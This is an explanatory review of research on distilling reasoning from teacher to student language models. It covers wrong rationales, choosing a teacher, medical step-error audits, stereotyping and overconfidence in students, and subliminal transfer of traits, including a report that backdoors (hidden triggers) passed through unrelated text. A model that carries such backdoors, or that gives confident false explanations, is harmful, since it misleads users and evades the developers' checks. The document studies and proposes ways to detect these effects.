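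Students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. With the usual training loss, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct solutions and to 43.2% with wrong ones. A Llama student's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with correct solutions and to 26.7% with wrong ones. The set of wrong solutions was 16% larger, which may have helped a little. Results were similar with a teacher from a different family, Gemma 3 12B, and with training questions about science.

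Wrong solutions are also useful when correct ones are scarce. A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when Yu and colleagues added five times as many wrong ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. Developers usually discard every rationale that reaches the wrong answer, which may lower the student's score when the dataset is small.

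Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to organize a long piece of reasoning, using knowledge they already have. Two further experiments support this. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions. Students also gained about as much from problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as from a random selection. However, the first result is an average, so we can't tell from it what happened on problems where the teacher had repeatedly made the same mistake.

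These solutions were counted as wrong because of their final answers, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many were nearly right. Their example multiplies a long series of fractions in which most terms cancel. The wrong solution starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502, but it uses the right pattern and cancels the terms properly. A solution that missed the pattern might teach much less. Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which kinds of error do harm.

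### When people will read the explanation

All of these comparisons judge a rationale by the accuracy of the student's final answers. That is sensible if the reasoning only serves to reach an answer and nobody reads it. But accuracy is the wrong measure if the student has to explain a diagnosis to a patient or a solution to a pupil, because the explanation is then part of the product.

Bhambri and colleagues' results on bAbI illustrate the objection. The Qwen student trained on incorrect traces answered 95.2% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 94.4% of the one trained on correct traces. But it identified the type of question correctly in only 17.8% of its traces, compared with 60.6% for the other student. It also never cited the right facts, which the other did in 24.7% of its traces, so a reader would get a false explanation every time. A developer who looked only at the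 answers would have no reason to prefer the student trained on correct traces.

The same objection applies to the students trained on damaged digits and wrong solutions. Li et al. and Yu et al. measured whether those students' answers were right, so errors in the students' own reasoning need a separate check.

Bhambri and colleagues propose that developers train the student on whatever improves its answers and produce explanations for readers separately. Large companies do something similar when they hide a model's trace and show a summary. This approach works for a reader who wants a clear account of why an answer is right, but less well for one who wants to know how the model reached it, because a clear text written afterwards may have little to do with that process.

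### Eleven teachers and five students

The second half of the rule is that a stronger teacher is better. Yang, Lai and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote a trace for each of 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student was trained separately on each teacher's traces. The researchers did this three times, producing 165 trained students. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and three of the students.

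| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
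| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

A teacher's size did not predict how well its students would do (an average rank correlation of 0.01), and its own score predicted this only weakly (0.23). The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model was a worse teacher than the 20-billion-parameter version for all five students. Yang and colleagues conclude that no simple rule based on size or model family predicts which teacher suits which student.

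In their table, however, the smallest teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, came within one point of the best teacher for every student, so a developer could have used it for all of them with little loss. Four of the five students were also Qwen models, so its style may be closer to theirs. But the shared model family can't fully explain the result, because the 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher did worse than the small one with all five students.

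### The case for the stronger teacher

A small student may learn less from a very capable teacher than from a moderately capable one, because it can't reproduce the stronger teacher's reasoning. Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. If the gap were common, developers would have to try weaker teachers even when they had access to a strong one.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (April 2026) argue in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that this search is often unnecessary. They advise developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all. If it does, and the available teachers differ substantially in performance, they recommend choosing the stronger one.

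Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the capacity gap with Qwen2.5 students of six sizes, and added the students' scores before training, which the earlier study had left out. On five mathematics tests, most of the students scored lower after training than before. The earlier study had therefore mostly measured which teacher harmed the students less. It had also proposed mixing the traces of two teachers as a remedy, but its mixed training happened to update the student one-tenth as often, which seems to explain most of the benefit.

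Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which the students had more to learn. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. One task is to close a sequence of brackets, and another is to sort words alphabetically. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the students had between 0.5 and 7 billion. Each teacher supplied a rationale for every training question it had answered correctly.

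Overall, students of the smaller teacher averaged 67.5%, almost the same as the 68.0% for students of the larger one. The capacity gap was common in this comparison. The smaller teacher was better for the smallest students on 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. The gap was rarer in two other comparisons. It appeared on 2 of 10 tasks when one teacher wrote short rationales and the other wrote long traces, and on 1 of 5 tasks with two Gemma 2 teachers.

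The advice to choose the stronger teacher thus rests mainly on two tasks, brackets and sorting, where the teachers' own scores were far apart. On brackets, the students' accuracy differed by an average of 18.5 points depending on the teacher. Most of these results come from single training runs, which can be erratic, with about 100 test questions per task. On an arithmetic task that fell just short of the 30-point threshold, the larger teacher raised the smallest student from 27% to 89%, while the next larger student fell from 67% to 65%.

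### Why both findings can hold

A further experiment by Kajitsuka and colleagues largely reconciles the two studies. On the bracket task, the larger teacher had solved 90 training questions and the smaller one only 49. When the researchers trained on only the 44 questions that both had solved, the difference between the two teachers' students shrank from 18.5 points to 3.3. Across all 15 tasks, with the same restriction, training on the smaller teacher's explanations gave slightly better results, 65.7% against 64.3%.

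The stronger teacher therefore helped mostly by supplying more correct examples, and hardly at all by explaining them better. This advantage could not appear in Yang and colleagues' study, because every teacher wrote the same number of traces and the researchers apparently kept those with wrong answers. A developer who filters out wrong answers and has few questions is in the same situation as Kajitsuka and colleagues. If the developer has plenty of questions, or can ask a weaker teacher to try each one several times, the situation is closer to that in Yang and colleagues' study.

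The two studies also differed in the teachers they compared. Nine of Yang and colleagues' 11 teachers scored between 82 and 93, so few of them differed "substantially", and they came from several companies whose models reason in different styles. Kajitsuka and colleagues always compared two teachers from the same company, which in the main comparison differed mostly in size. A teacher's strength is more likely to make a difference when the teachers' styles are similar.

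The teacher's strength should also matter more when the student lacks knowledge that the teacher has. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on QwQ-32B's solutions, using only problems that the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with up to 256 attempts at each problem, it solved no more problems than it had before this training.

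Kim and colleagues compared it with a version of the same student that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 of R1's responses. Within 256 attempts, DeepSeek's version solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems, and the untrained student solved 56.7%. They conclude that a student can solve new problems only if its teacher provides new knowledge, and that better reasoning habits only make it more consistent. This is plausible and fits Yu and colleagues' results, but DeepSeek's version also had at least 25 times as much training text, and the difference on AIME is four problems out of 30.

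### Measuring the fit between a trace and a student

If neither ratings nor the teacher's strength can identify the best traces, a developer can try to measure how well each trace suits the student. The simplest measure is the average surprisal of the trace's tokens. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigns to it, and this equals the student's training loss on that token. A trace with low average surprisal is close to what the student would have written.

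Low surprisal is a poor guide to which traces a student learns most from, because it learns nothing from a trace that is entirely familiar. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on traces from six teachers, the traces from Magistral-Small had the lowest average surprisal, 0.55, and led to a score of 47.6. Traces from Qwen3-8B were slightly more surprising, at 0.65, and led to a score of 52.0. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B were the most surprising, at 1.36, and led to a score of only 42.7.

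Yang and colleagues therefore look for text that is unfamiliar but still within the student's reach. They combine surprisal with rank, which is a token's position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

where both sums run over all the tokens in the trace. Lower is better. Three single tokens show how it works:

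| The student's view of the token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unexpected, but among its top choices | 0.1 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.3 |
| Far from anything it would write | 0.0001 | over 100 | 9.21 | 10.9 |

The token in the middle has the best ratio. The student would probably not have chosen it, but it was among the student's likelier options, so the student can learn from it without changing much else. Summing the ranks and surprisals over the whole trace before dividing keeps the expected tokens, which make up most of any text, from dominating the result.

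Across the teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores. Yang and colleagues also had a language model judge the quality of the traces, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the students' scores. They then used each measure to choose one of 33 traces for every problem. Choosing by judged quality raised the five students' average score from 44.0 with random choice to 48.5, and choosing by the ratio raised it to 51.3. No one has run the same comparison with human ratings.

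The ratio is sensitive to the limit on the rank, and its average correlation drops to 0.70 when the limit is 50 instead of 100. The researchers tested it almost entirely on mathematics. It also doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. A rationale built on the mistaken idea that light things float could score very well, because a small model probably already leans towards that idea.

*Beyond Imitation* describes a more direct measure of fit for Qwen3 students, called prefix recovery. The researchers show a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and have it write the rest four times from each point. The share of correct endings shows how well the student can use that solution. On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery rose from 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from solutions the smallest student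 had struggled to continue.

Prefix recovery is easier to interpret than the ratio, but it requires 12 runs per trace, while the ratio needs only one pass through the student. High recovery may also mean only that the student could have solved the problem without help. Counting how often it succeeds with no prefix would test for this. The researchers used prefix recovery to decide when a more resource-intensive form of distillation is worthwhile, so it is still unclear whether choosing traces by recovery produces better students.

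A developer who can retrain the teacher can also adapt it to the student. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a teacher for correct answers and for reasoning close to the student's own predictions, and to penalize it for padding. The teacher was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was one-sixth that size. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 39.2 to 45.5. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, as students usually do with rationales, the average rose from 37.4 to 41.1.

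Training the teacher with reinforcement learning seems to preserve its own ability. In a preliminary test, Lei and colleagues trained the teacher to imitate the student's predictions, and the teacher's accuracy on questions about dates fell from 59.2% to 43.8%. Its student's accuracy rose to 38.5% at first, then fell as the teacher got worse. When they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the teacher only for staying close to the student's predictions, the teacher still scored 58.5%, but its student reached only 33.1%.

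Most developers can't retrain a frontier model, but they can compare several teachers using a small sample from each before choosing one. Yang and colleagues tried this with six teachers and 200 traces from each. The two teachers that their ratio ranked highest for each student led to an average score of 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the two that were actually best and 45.7 for the two largest.

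## What the student takes over from its teacher

Developers usually check the teacher's explanations before training and the student's answers afterwards, so the student's explanations may go unread. The fifth premise is that the student's explanations become as dependable as the teacher's, and that nothing unwanted comes with them. Judges gave an early reason to doubt this when they rated MentaLLaMA's explanations much lower than ChatGPT's on professionality. More recent work has examined a student's explanations one step at a time.

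### Better answers, worse steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The explanations answered multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept only explanations that reached the correct answer, then tested the student on 1,273 new questions before and after training.

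| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The training succeeded by the first three measures, which developers usually report. But the share of false steps in the student's explanations rose to about half, compared with 17.3% for the teacher on the same questions.

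To get these rates, Jiang and colleagues took one explanation per question from each model and used a program to split it into steps by numbered item, or by paragraph if there were no numbered items. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, without the rest of the explanation, so a persuasive overall argument could not influence it. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and judge only whether the medical content was correct, wrong or uncertain. It labeled about 9% of the steps "uncertain".

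Before training, the student's explanations averaged 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones. After training, they averaged 3.2 of each. The share of wrong steps rose because wrong steps increased by about a third and correct steps fell by more than 40%.

Answers could improve at the same time because the correct option had often received some of the student's votes already. The vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the runner-up before training. Training mostly moved votes between options, which takes much less knowledge than writing a correct paragraph about symptoms and mechanisms. A user who asks a question only once also gets a smaller benefit, 3.4 percentage points instead of the headline 9.7.

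Jiang and colleagues suspect that the student learned to write like an expert without gaining the expert's knowledge. A strong teacher can usually state correctly which finding rules out which disease. The student learns to include such statements in its explanations, whether or not it has learned the facts behind them. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have not established the cause. They also tested another possibility, that the student settles on an answer first and then makes up support for it. If so, training should have raised the probability the student assigned to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning, but that probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

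### Whether the judge was at fault

The untrained student often wrote numbered outlines and the trained one wrote smoother prose, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether style explained the gap in judged errors. They had Kimi rewrite each student's steps in the other's style and judge them again. Among the rewrites that preserved the content, the step-error rate was 26.1% for the untrained student and 47.7% for the trained one. Kimi did the rewriting, the content check and the judging, so this control is not fully independent. The gap also remained when a program cut all the explanations into pieces of equal length.

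The answer key could also mislead the judge into marking a step wrong merely because it considers a diagnosis other than the correct one. When Kimi judged 500 of the questions without seeing the answer, the error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. For steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8% with the answer visible, but only from 33.2% to 43.3% with it hidden, and this smaller rise could be due to chance.

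The gap was in the same direction with two smaller judges. The rates were 9.7% and 17.3% with GLM-4-32B, and 18.2% and 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. This is weak support, because both judges labeled more than half of the steps uncertain. If all the uncertain steps were correct, the gap would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan, but would still be 18 points for Kimi.

The best check on the judges came from a clinical expert, who assessed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Weighted to represent the full set, the error rates the expert found were 27.4% for the untrained student, 40.7% for the trained one and 2.4% for the teacher. If each model supplied a third of the steps, the 13.3-point rise after training has a standard error of about nine points, so this check alone could not have established the rise. The difference between the trained student and its teacher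 is much too large to be due to chance. The expert also found far fewer errors in the teacher's explanations than Kimi did, which suggests that Kimi was too strict. Jiang and colleagues ask readers to rely on the direction of the change rather than the exact percentages.

The step-error rate rose even among explanations with correct answers. On 784 questions, both versions of the student reached the correct answer in the explanation that Kimi judged, and the rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who used the trained student's explanations to train another model would pass on many false medical statements, even after the usual filtering for correct answers.

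An expert would find the problem by reading the student's own explanations step by step and comparing them with the untrained student's. An overall rating from 0 to 3 might well miss it, because many of the false steps sounded plausible and pointed to the right answer. Reading the teacher's explanations before training would have given no warning, since they were the cleanest of the three. The student's wording would not have warned a reader either, because the student hedged about as often after training as before.

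### Where the pattern stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other student models and in other subjects. They used two more medical tests, MedMCQA and MedBullets5, as well as ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics.

| Student and test | Accuracy, before and after | Step-error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6%, 80.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
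| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6%, 59.4% | 32.2%, 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4%, 57.4% | 65.5%, 78.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6%, 94.6% | 9.2%, 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4%, 92.6% | 6.7%, 11.3% |

Mistral-7B is the exception among the student models in medicine. It started out much weaker than the others, and Jiang and colleagues think it learned some of the medicine it lacked from the explanations. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because Kimi labelled 14.9% of Mistral's steps uncertain after training and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, the improvement would disappear.

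On ARC-Challenge the student had little to gain, because it already answered most questions correctly, and little to lose, because explanations of school science questions are short and closely tied to their answers. In mathematics, the student's steps got worse, but its teacher, DeepSeek, had a step-error rate of 8.8% on GSM8K, higher than the untrained student's. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't count this as a repetition of the medical result. It is still bad news for a developer, since the student made more mistakes in its steps and gained almost no accuracy.

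The harm thus seems greatest when a short answer reveals little about a long explanation and the student is already good enough to sound like an expert. Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher, improved the student less but also did less harm. The eight-billion-parameter student trained on its explanations reached 78.8% with voting and had a step-error rate of 41.1%. However, the two teachers' students were about equally unreliable when judged by Hunyuan.

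### Reasoning or only its manner

Some researchers conclude from results like these that students only imitate the sound of reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this by comparing the length of reasoning traces with the time people need for the same problems. The title refers to two Chinese sayings, one about a man who copies how others walk and forgets his own way of walking, and the other about a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from.

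The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer traces for problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for six students trained on its output, compared with 0.53 for instruction-tuned versions of the same models that had not learned from R1. The students matched the teacher's typical length but did not adjust it to the problem as closely as the teacher did.

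That is good evidence that the students failed to learn when to think longer. It is weaker evidence that they failed to learn to reason, because they averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions. Hu and colleagues also conclude that a student lengthens its output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. But they get this factor by comparing the students' and ordinary models' average tokens per correct answer, and these averages can't show whether the factor changes from one problem to the next.

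Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, found that students carry some of what they learn from a teacher over to new problems. The researchers gave trained students competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, then calculated the probability that the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student each gave to every sentence in the answers. If a student writes "Let me check the boundary cases first", and the teacher gives this an average probability of 0.6 per token but the untrained student only 0.1, the sentence counts as coming from the teacher. If the two give it similar probabilities, and training made it more likely, it counts as an existing habit that training strengthened.

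Together, these two kinds of sentence made up more than 70% of the students' output on average. In one of the models, correct solutions had more sentences from the teacher in their early parts than incorrect solutions did. But in smaller students, strengthened habits were more common in incorrect solutions, so training had also encouraged some that did not help. Liu and colleagues estimate where a sentence came from, but their method can't be used to distinguish a valid inference from a typical turn of phrase. They observe that many of the early sentences analyze the question and plan what to do, which could be useful even if it is only a habit.

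Attention gives a more internal measure of what the student takes over. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on another model's reasoning and compared which sentences each model attended to most as it read a reasoning trace. The two agreed more after training than before. The researchers call this a first sanity check, and it covers one pair of models and 128 traces.

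*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) comes close to separating the teacher's habits from the content of the solutions. The teacher was a copy of the student that could also see reference solutions. Letting the teacher think before answering raised the students' accuracy by 7.6 to 28.9 points, measured with the students' own thinking mode switched off. Shuffling the reference solutions changed accuracy by about two points at most. The students had evidently learned to work through problems even in the mode meant for direct answers, and some left stray markers from the thinking mode in their output.

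Together, the studies suggest that students acquire working habits that carry over to new problems, but not the knowledge to use them well everywhere. In mathematics, a student that has learned to check its work can often determine whether the check succeeds. Ruling out other diagnoses requires knowledge of the diseases, and a student that has learned the habit without that knowledge produces false statements.

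Readers cannot easily tell skill from imitation, because a student can copy the look of a good explanation. Testing the student on altered problems reveals more. For mathematics, a developer could use Ye and colleagues' test on similar problems with different numbers. For medicine, a developer could change one finding in a case so that the usual diagnosis no longer fits, and see whether the student's explanation changes too.

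### Stereotypes and toxic language

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied behavior unrelated to problem solving. They compared models trained on a reasoning teacher's output with ordinary instruction-tuned models, using prompts that might draw out stereotypes or toxic language. A language model judged whether a reply was stereotyped, and an automatic scorer rated toxicity.

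| | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions that encourage bias without naming a group | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity score, instructions that forbid toxic content | 13.46% | 13.77% |

Stereotyping at least doubled, while toxicity barely changed. Another group in the study, trained on reasoning traces through what Kini and colleagues class as supervised fine-tuning, showed nearly the reverse, with a toxicity score of 41.93% under neutral instructions but stereotyped replies only 4.46% of the time. Since both groups learned from reasoning text, the particular models and data probably matter more than the name of the method. Some changes were improvements. When examples in the prompt encouraged models to reveal personal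 data, the distilled models did so 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the instruction-tuned ones.

Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. Their main results do not include the teachers' own rates of stereotyping, so it is hard to say whether the students took over the bias or lost earlier training that had limited it. Kini and colleagues also treat a general Qwen model as the starting point for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, while Hu and colleagues treat a Qwen model specialized in mathematics as the starting point for the same student, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the actual starting model never had much training against stereotypes, the student can't have lost that training during distillation.

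A student may lose its teacher's good qualities, which is as much a risk as picking up bad ones. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that developers should report these losses in a "Distillation Loss Statement". The statement would give the intended use, the teacher's qualities that matter for that use, how well the student preserved them, and why the remaining losses are acceptable. A medical assistant, for example, would need tests of whether it refers difficult cases to someone else. The proposal is sensible, though many of these qualities are hard to measure, especially when the teacher is a closed model.

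People who read the teacher's explanations would probably not foresee that the student might stereotype more after training. Algebra solutions contain no stereotypes, but training on them may still weaken the student's restraint against stereotyping. When the explanations are about people, a bias can be visible only across many of them, such as attributing chest pain to anxiety more often in women. A developer can detect such a bias by giving the student pairs of cases that differ only in the person's sex or ethnicity. Running the same tests on the teacher, and on the student before its training, would show where the bias came from.

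### Borrowed confidence

A teacher model can assign high probability to wrong answers. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher whose average confidence in its answers was 74.5%, although only 44.7% of them were correct. A student that learned to match its probabilities exactly would be overconfident by the same amount, about 30 percentage points.

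Students can also become overconfident when the teacher's confidence is justified. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines a form of distillation in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. The teacher can see extra evidence that the student never gets, such as the correct solution. Suppose the student answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. The teacher has seen the solution and is nearly certain at every step, so the student lowers its loss by writing as if it were certain too. In use, the student still gets 40% of these questions wrong, but it no longer writes or acts as if it might be wrong.

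The researchers' proof applies to that method, but rationales written by a teacher that was shown the label, such as GPT-5.4's on dementia, should create the same problem. When a teacher is given the outcome, it has no reason to express the uncertainty that a prediction would call for.

The teacher's guidance can also be wrong. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had a small Qwen student attempt each question several times and checked which attempts the distillation loss would favor. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, the loss favored a wrong answer over a correct one for 59.7% of questions with an eight-billion-parameter teacher and 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. In mathematics, the figure was 35% to 39%. The paper lists overconfident false statements among the results of such misleading signals.

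Not every student becomes overconfident. The medical student model's calibration error fell by almost two thirds, and rationales also improved calibration on most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that "a student need not inherit the teacher's calibration", but hardly any studies have tested whether students that carry out long tasks as agents do. Calibration can also improve for a student's final answers but not for its explanations. The medical student's confidence became a better guide to whether its answer was right, but its wording did not reflect that more of its steps were wrong.

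Reader ratings are likely to make this problem worse, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. To check for it, a developer can test the student on questions with known answers, group its answers by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. For explanations, the developer can compare the error rate of firmly worded steps with that of hedged ones, before and after training.

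### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from training data in which no reader could notice it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything except properly formatted numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists, and it became much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, note that such traits also passed through computer code and reasoning traces.

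A student can also pick up its teacher's preferences from worked solutions, which are closer to the explanations developers train on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) used solutions to school mathematics problems, as well as numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols and code, and measured how training on one teacher's output changed the student's preference for each of 30 animals, cities or colors. The student often came to prefer something related to the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald itself.

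Some other option gained more than the teacher's favorite in 75.3% of cases. Chance alone would put at least one of the 29 other options ahead nearly every time, so the stronger evidence is that related options gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 settings. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss other changes in the student.

### What carries the trait

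Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that is fairly simple. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change a model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. Blank and colleagues calculated what the instruction to love an animal does to the teacher:

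v_teacher = average over prompts x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

where h is the model's activations. They found that training gives the student a similar vector of its own. Adding the student's vector to an untrained copy reproduced much of the preference, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers hardly acquired the trait at all.

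The vector makes the word "owl" more likely, but it also happens to change which digits the model picks. A student that learns to predict those digits can lower its loss by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites related work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

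This also explains why a shared base model matters. In a different model, the direction that stands for owls affects digits differently, so the numbers contain no signal it can use. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's trait vectors to OLMo, it got worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same instructions.

A single steering vector may not explain everything a student takes over from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students got better at counting letters by training on unrelated text written by a teacher that had this skill. The best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the strongest student reached 59.8%. More worryingly, the researchers also passed on backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behavior.

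Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning cheaply. The original table of parameters W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

B and A are two thin tables, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. A student named the wolf in 1.0% of its responses after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, against a baseline of 8.9%. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. At rank 32, removing the system prompt reduced the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

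Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, so the two groups disagree more about what the facts mean than about the facts themselves. The risk is still real, because many developers use LoRA, including Jiang and colleagues in the medical audit. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

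Most developers who train a small open model on a frontier model's explanations are using two different base models, so they are probably safe from this effect. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on explanations written by a fine-tuned copy of itself, which is a popular way to make training data. However, using different base models does not fully prevent the effect. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues have passed traits between different architectures using ordinary language, and suggest that attempts with numbers mostly failed because different models represent numbers differently.

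Nobody could find such a trait by reading and rating the explanations, because the student can acquire it even after filters remove every mention of it. The simplest precaution is to start the student from a different base model than the teacher's. A developer who can't do that should test the student's behavior broadly, including for related traits, with both the system prompt used in training and the one planned for use. It may also be possible to find a trait in the student's parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified acquired traits from the added LoRA weights alone, without seeing the training data.

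### Ten generations

A student's explanations can become the training text for another student. Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait survives when this kind of training is repeated. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers generated by the fine-tuned one. They trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and continued for ten generations. They ran three separate chains.

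The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never did in 300 answers. Most of the drop came in the first generation, and the decline after that was slow.

When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. Adding one of these shifts to an untrained model made it mention owls, even without a system prompt. A behavioral test can therefore miss a trait that the model still has and would show in another context.

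These chains probably show the trait at its most persistent. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, and the trait died out. The study covers one harmless trait in one model, with a fresh copy trained at each generation. Continuing to train the same copy might give a different result.

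Nobody has repeated the medical audit over several generations, so it is unknown whether false steps would keep accumulating. Roe and colleagues did study repeated training on text that openly expressed a trait, again starting from the original model each time. According to Vo and colleagues' summary of that study, the seven traits tested usually weakened or stayed the same. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse, so a reader might have noticed that something was wrong.
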